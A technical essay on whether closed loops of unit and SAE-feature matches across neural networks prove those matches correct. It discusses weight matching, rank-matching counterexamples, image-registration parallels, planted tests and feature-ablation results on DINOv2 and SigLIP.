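The alignment of strong directions can't be the whole explanation. Ito and colleagues measure alignment with a score that is 1 if all the directions line up and near 0 if they are unrelated. For VGG11 and ResNet20, weight matching raises this score only to about 0.2, even when counting only directions with at least 30% of the largest strength. After two steps, we would expect a score of about $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ if the alignment were spread evenly over all directions, but it would stay at 0.2 if the same fifth of the directions lined up perfectly in every pair of networks and the rest not at all. Composition therefore depends on whether all the networks share the same few directions, much as loop closure depends on whether there is a core of stable units. Reporting the alignment for each direction would help distinguish these cases.

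Aligning the strong directions well is also not enough for successful merging. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, weight matching raised the score to about 0.5, compared with 0.2 for the smaller networks, but the merged networks reached only 40% accuracy, compared with 76% for the originals. Ito and colleagues suspect this is because the inputs to many layers of ResNet50 do not point along the strong directions. They did not test composed matches on ImageNet.

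### Chains through the layers of a language model

In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) chained matches between SAE features to find out how long a feature persists as text passes through a language model. Their main experiments use a single model, Gemma 2, with one SAE of about 16,000 features for each layer.

Their method, SAE Match, finds the one-to-one match that brings the weights of two SAEs as close together as possible. In these SAEs, a feature becomes active only when its input exceeds a learned threshold $\theta_i$, and both the hidden states and the thresholds grow from layer to layer. To account for this growth, Balagansky and colleagues multiply each decoder vector by $\theta_i$ and divide the corresponding encoder weights by it before matching. This leaves the SAE's reconstruction unchanged but makes the sizes of the vectors reflect the scale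 of each layer, which improved the matches.

They matched the features of layers 10, 12 and 20 to those of every later layer in two ways. The direct match compares the two layers' SAEs, while the composed match chains the matches between neighbouring layers. GPT-4o mini then compared written descriptions of the matched features and rated each pair as different (1), possibly similar (2) or the same (3).

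The average score fell gradually with distance, and the features remained noticeably similar for about five layers. The composed match did about as well as the direct one over short distances, especially in later layers, but the two diverged over longer distances.

Balagansky and colleagues did not check whether features return to themselves around a loop. They had already computed both permutations, so they could have followed each feature along the composed match and back along the direct one. Their score can't replace a count of the features that return. An average of 2 could mean that all pairs are vaguely similar, or that half are the same and half are unrelated. Two different features may also have nearly the same description, and a match that swapped them would still look right.

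Layers of one model also differ from separately trained networks in that each layer transforms the features of the one before, so a feature may change a little at every step until it means something else. The composed match follows these gradual changes, while the direct match is whichever feature in the distant layer is most similar, so the two can disagree even if neither contains an error. Composition causes only part of the decline with distance, because the direct matches also get worse.

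Some steps are also much weaker than others. Before layer 10, GPT-4o mini rated almost no pairs of features from neighbouring layers as the same. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in sparsity between the SAEs. On average, 141 features are active at once in the SAE for layer 2, compared with 59 for layer 3 and 125 for layer 4. When they chose SAEs with more similar sparsity, the matched features predicted the next layer's hidden states better. A chain that started in the early layers would therefore reflect how the SAEs were trained more than how features develop in the model.

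More recent studies have the data for a proper loop test on language models, but use it for other purposes. The 96 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues form 142,880 triangles, but their analysis of stable features relies on matches between pairs. Neither their paper nor the study of Rosetta neurons reports a closure rate for SAE features or for neurons in language models.

### Width, matching objective and chain length

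Wider networks merge better after matching, both directly and through a third network. The singular value analysis suggests an explanation that doesn't require their units to match better. As networks get wider, a smaller share of the directions is strong, and the inputs point more closely along the strong ones, so fewer directions need to line up for two networks to merge. Ito and colleagues found that the alignment of the strong directions rose with width, while the alignment averaged over all directions fell. The barrier could therefore fall while the closure rate stays the same or drops. None of these four studies measured a closure rate at different widths.

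Matching by similarity has a clear advantage over matching by loss when we chain matches. Two units that both closely resemble a third also resemble each other to some extent, whereas two networks can each merge well with a third and still merge badly with each other. But even weight matching composes only partly. It produced the open loop that Crisostomi and colleagues reported, and in the experiments of Sharma and colleagues, using it to match two networks through a third left a much higher barrier than using it to match them directly.

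The number of steps seems to matter less than how different the networks are at each step. Passing through one independently trained network roughly doubled the loss of accuracy in most of Ito and colleagues' weight matching experiments, while adding two steps between networks with a shared training history did little harm and sometimes helped. Only Balagansky and colleagues varied the length of the chain systematically, and in their experiment a longer chain also meant a greater distance between layers. An experiment could separate the two effects by chaining matches through increasing numbers of independently trained networks while always comparing the same layer.

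## Whether a closed loop shows that the matches are right

If every unit has one true counterpart in every other network, a correct set of one-to-one matches always closes.

Matches can close the loop and still be wrong. Three networks of five units each have $120^3 = 1{,}728{,}000$ possible sets of matches. Of these, 14,400 (one in 120) close the loop perfectly, but only one is right.

### Matching by rank

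Loops can close even when the matching procedure never compares what the units respond to. Suppose we rank the units of every network by their average activation, then match the most active unit in A with the most active unit in B, the second with the second, and so on. The ranks act as a common reference space, so loops of any length close.

In this example, all three networks contain the same three units, but their average activations come in a different order.

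| Rank | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | edges | sky | faces |
| 2 | faces | edges | sky |
| 3 | sky | faces | edges |

The matching sends network A's edge detector to network B's sky detector, then to network C's face detector, and then back to A's edge detector. The closure rate is 100%, although all nine pairs are wrong. More data makes the ranks more stable but doesn't correct the matches.

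Nobody would match networks this way on purpose, but a standard method can end up doing it. The activation matching of Ainsworth and colleagues maximises the sum of products between the activations of paired units. If unit $i$ in A and unit $j$ in B respond independently, the average of their product is $m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are their average activations. The best match then maximises

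$$\sum_i m_i\, m_{\pi(i)},$$

where $\pi(i)$ is the partner of unit $i$. A sum of this kind is largest when the largest number goes with the largest, the second with the second, and so on. Two networks with nothing in common are therefore matched by rank, and loops through them close except where sampling noise swaps units with similar averages. Correlations avoid this because they subtract the averages first. The activation similarity that Suvorikova and colleagues use for SAE features does not subtract them. For unrelated features that are either off or on at a fixed strength, it leads to a ranking by how often they fire.

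The null tests described earlier detect this problem. Shuffling one network's inputs doesn't change any unit's average activation, so matching units by the rank of that average closes loops just as well on shuffled data as on real data.

### Wrong matches that agree with each other

Loops also close if all the matches are made through one reference network, even if those matches are random. This can happen by accident. Suppose a researcher reorders B and C to fit A, saves the reordered copies, and later runs weight matching on them. The search starts from the saved order, so the supposedly direct match between B and C may come mostly from their earlier matches to A.

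Errors on different legs can also cancel. Suppose the match from A to B swaps the dog and cat detectors, and the match from B to C swaps them back. Both units return to themselves, although two of their three matches are wrong. If a layer consists of near-identical pairs and each match swaps a pair with 10% probability, about 4% of the units that return do so after two swaps. If the probability is 30%, the share is 36%.

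Cancellation can be complete if the fault lies in a single network. Let $Q$ be any permutation of B's units, and apply it to both matches that involve B:

$$P_{AC}\,(P_{CB}\,Q^\top)\,(Q\,P_{BA}) = P_{AC}\,P_{CB}\,P_{BA}.$$

The loop is unchanged even if $Q$ makes every match to and from B wrong. A bug that saves B's activations under the wrong unit numbers would have this effect. Adding more networks doesn't help, because $Q$ cancels in every loop that passes through B.

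### The same lesson from image registration

Image registration finds, for each point in one image, the corresponding point in another, for example in brain scans of two patients. A common check is to compute a map in each direction, apply one after the other, and measure how far a point ends up from where it started. This is the two-step loop described earlier, and maps that pass the check are called inverse consistent.

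In image registration, a map that moves no points passes the closed-loop test perfectly, whether or not the two images line up. In *Image Similarity and Tissue Overlaps as Surrogates for Image Registration Accuracy*, Rohlfing (2011) examined this test, known as inverse consistency, along with three other popular measures: image similarity, image difference and the overlap of labelled tissues. Even in combination, they could not distinguish accurate from inaccurate registrations.

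Image registration has a close parallel to the ranking counterexample. *“Nonparametric Local Smoothing” is not image registration* (Rohlfing and Avants, 2012) describes a tool that pairs the pixels of two images by brightness rank. If the images have a similar range of brightness, moving each pixel to its partner's position reproduces the other image almost exactly. The map is also inverse consistent. But it can send a pixel from the skull to any equally bright place in the other scan, so it is not evidence of anatomical correspondence.

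Rohlfing and Avants criticise an image registration method whose developers had judged it by image similarity alone. The method made the images look alike, but its maps were not accurate. *Tools and recommendations for commissioning and quality assurance of deformable image registration*, a guide for radiotherapy, notes more generally that scoring a registration by the similarity measure it optimised gives biased results. For neural networks, too, evidence that the matches in a closed loop are right has to come from something the matcher did not use.

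### Planting a known match

One way to check whether a matcher's matches are right is to run it on two networks whose true match is known, such as network A and a copy of A with its units shuffled, and count how many units it pairs correctly.

A matcher that can't match a network to a shuffled copy of itself is useless, but this test is easy to pass. *Find the Lady* (2023) recovers a shuffled layer by comparing only the neurons' incoming weights, since each neuron has a cosine similarity of 1 with its own copy and less with all the others. Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026), in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening*, report that weight matching recovers 100% of the units in a shuffled copy, and that most existing methods can solve such tests. They find that independently trained networks are much harder to match, especially NeRFs, small networks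 that each store a three-dimensional scene in their weights. In these networks, the similarities between units are noisy and ambiguous.

Matching independently trained networks is much harder than matching a network to its shuffled copy. Matching a network to its shuffled copy reduces the distance between their weights to zero. For the independently trained networks that Ito and colleagues studied, weight matching reduced the distance by at most about 20%.

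Matching by rank also passes the planted test, because a unit and its copy have the same average activation. Rescaling the copy's units can reveal this flaw. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In such a network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes the unit's average activation but not the network's output. Rescaling units by different factors therefore scrambles their ranks but leaves correlations unchanged.

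*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* includes a planted test of this kind for SAEs. The test shuffles each SAE's features and rescales them by random factors between about 0.14 and 7.4. Matching by decoder direction recovered the shuffle every time.

Adding independent noise to the copy leaves the test unrealistically easy. If noise lowers the correlation between a unit and its copy to $r$, another unit that correlates with the original at $s$ will correlate with the copy at only $rs$, so the true partner is still the best match, given enough data. A harder test would start from a partly trained network, shuffle the units in a copy, and finish training both networks with the data in different orders. The earlier the networks split, the more they should resemble independently trained ones. If they split too early, however, a unit and its copy may take on different roles,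 and the planted match is no longer the right one.

### New inputs, and separate inputs for each leg

A matcher that searches many candidates will find some that fit by accident. With 100 inputs, the correlation between two unrelated units has a standard error of about 0.1, and the highest of 512 such correlations is typically about 0.3, so a unit with no counterpart would seem to have a weak one. On new inputs, the correlation of that pair should fall to about zero, while a real match should keep most of its correlation. Testing on new inputs also exposes matching by rank of average activation, as long as one measures the correlation between partners. The closure rate alone would not expose it, because average activations hardly change from one set of inputs to another and the ranks would still close the loop.

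If all three legs use the same inputs, one odd input can also affect every match. Suppose 100 images include one that strongly excites three otherwise unrelated units, one in each network. If each unit's response to it is ten times its usual variation, all three pairs correlate at about 0.5. The units may then be matched with each other, and the loop closes because of a single image. Using a different third of the images for each leg confines the odd image to one leg, but makes the standard errors about 1.7 times as large.

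The three sets should be random parts of the same data. If each leg used a different topic, a loop could stay open because features behave differently on each topic, even if every match is right for its own data. Suvorikova and colleagues compared how SAE features in TinyStories-1M divide their weight among counterparts when the stories are about animals and when they are about families. The shares differed significantly between the two topics in 91 of 120 tests.

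### When decoder directions and activations disagree

Suvorikova and colleagues' extreme cases, mentioned earlier, show how a loop of SAE features can close under one similarity measure and fail to close under another. The SAEs in both cases reconstruct their inputs perfectly.

In their first construction, the hidden state always points in the same direction $g$ and varies only in its strength $z$. One feature fires when $z$ is at most 2, and the other when $z$ is greater than 2. They never fire together, but both add $g$ to the reconstruction, so their decoder vectors are identical. If three SAEs all contain these two features, matching by activation pairs each feature with the one that fires over the same range of $z$, and the loop closes. Matching by decoder direction gives every pairing the same score, so whether the loop closes depends on how the solver breaks ties.

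The second construction is the reverse of the first. The hidden state is $z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are perpendicular. One feature adds $zg_1$ and the other adds $zg_2$, so they always fire together with equal strength. The decoder loop closes, but whether the activation loop closes depends on how ties are broken.

Two ways of matching features can each give a perfectly closed loop and still contradict each other. *Carrying Feature Ablations* also tests copies of an SAE that keep every decoder vector but exchange the encoder vectors among the features, so that each feature fires when a different one used to. Across an SAE and two such copies, matching by decoder direction gives similarities of 1 and a closed loop, and so does matching by activation. But the two methods disagree about every feature when they match the original to either copy. Neither is right, because no feature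 in a copy both fires at the same times and adds the same direction as a feature in the original.

What a feature does to the model depends on both. If the later layers act roughly like a fixed matrix $J$, Suvorikova and colleagues show that the similarity between the effects of removing features $j$ and $k$ is

$$\rho_{jk}\cdot\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k),$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is their activation similarity and $d_j$ and $d_k$ are their decoder vectors. Even nearly parallel decoder vectors can have opposite effects. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and of length 1, the vectors $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$ have a cosine similarity of 0.98. But if the later layers ignore $u$, only $0.1v$ and $-0.1v$ matter.

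### Removing a feature and its match

*Carrying Feature Ablations*, published in November 2026, measures these effects directly. It uses two twelve-layer image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector (a token). It trains five SAEs with different seeds on one layer of a model, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to match their features by decoder direction.

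To remove a feature, the study subtracts its contribution, which is its activation times its decoder vector, from every token at that layer. The later layers then run as usual, and $\delta$ is the resulting change in the model's output. Separately, it removes the feature's match in another SAE, which gives a change $\delta'$. The error is

$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

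summed over 500 images that the SAEs were not trained on. A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, meaning that the two changes differ by at most half the size of the first.

Each setting had 2,560 pairs, with 128 features from each of the five SAEs paired with their matches in the other four. In the table, a match is strong if the two features' decoder vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.7 and their encoder vectors do too.

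| Model and layer | Features per SAE | Strong matches | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 20% | 12% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 6,144 | 51% | 41% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 79% | 70% |

Pairs almost never passed by chance. When the partners of the same features were shuffled at random, none of the 4,608 pairs passed. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random decoder vectors, either. The shares of pairs that passed were almost the same on another 500 images.

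In DINOv2, the share that passes rises from 12% at layer 6 to 41% at layer 11 for SAEs of the same width. This comparison covers only two depths, and the test was designed on the wider layer 11 SAEs. The layer 6 SAEs are much denser, with 552 features active per token compared with 76 for the narrower layer 11 SAEs, so depth may not be the cause of the increase.

A removal at layer 6 also passes through six more layers, while a removal at layer 11 passes through only one, so small differences can grow more after a removal at layer 6. This explains little of the gap, because comparing the two contributions at layer 6, before any later layer runs, correctly predicts the outcome for all but 34 of the 2,560 pairs. Most failures therefore begin in the SAEs.

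That comparison also shows why a high decoder similarity isn't enough. At the layer itself, the error equals

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the decoder vectors, $\rho$ is the activation similarity, and $r$ is the strength of the second feature's activations relative to the first. Even with the best possible $r$, the error is $1 - (c\rho)^2$, so it can be at most 0.25 only if $c\rho$ is at least 0.87. Two features that always fire together but have a decoder similarity of 0.7, the usual cut-off, have an error of at least 0.51.

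The study also tested whether groups of features do better than single ones, which bears on the view that single units are the wrong things to match. It replaced the single match with up to eight features from the other SAE, or with a weighted sum of all of them. For DINOv2 at layer 6, 304 pairs passed with the single match, 304 with up to eight features, and 345 with the weighted sum. Among the 2,048 pairs at that layer that were not strong matches, using up to eight features made none pass, and the weighted sum made two pass. If the other SAE had split most of these features up differently, groups should have made many more pairs pass. Many of these features probably have no counterpart in the other SAE, or at least none that a fixed sum can express.

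### The case for trusting closure

Defenders of the loop test can accept all these counterexamples and reply that each depends on a matching method that a careful study can avoid. Ranking compares units on a single number, and using a reference network makes the legs depend on each other. If the three legs are estimated independently and the similarity measure compares what units respond to, there is no reason to expect wrong matches to lead back to the starting unit.

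A rough calculation supports this. Suppose each match in a layer of 512 units is right with probability $p$, and wrong matches go to random units. All three matches are right with probability $p^3$, and the unit then returns. If exactly one is wrong, the unit can't return, and if two or three are wrong, it returns with a probability of about 1 in 511. For $p = 0.5$, about 99% of the units that return have three correct matches. For $p = 0.2$, 82% still do, but fewer than 1% of all units return. Accidental returns outnumber the real ones only when nearly all matches are wrong, as at $p = 0.1$.

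I think this reply is right, but it depends heavily on the assumption that errors are random. Near-identical units get matched in each other's place in every network, and using separate data doesn't prevent that. It also doesn't protect against a similarity measure that partly reflects how active a unit is. Detecting such a measure still requires shuffled inputs or a planted test with rescaled units.

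The ablation results give the defenders some further support. At DINOv2 layer 6, if successful matches were scattered at random over the 640 features, with a 12% chance of passing, we would expect fewer than one feature to pass in all four other SAEs, but 50 did. For SigLIP, the expected number was 19 and 211 passed. The same features tend to match well across the SAEs, as they would if a stable core existed.

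However, these features all start from one SAE, and the study did not check whether their partners match each other. Passing does not guarantee that they do. For example, removing a feature's match in B might change the output half as much as removing the feature itself in A, and removing the next match in C might change it a quarter as much, all in the same direction. Both steps just pass, with an error of 0.25 each, but A and C fail when compared directly, with an error of 0.56.
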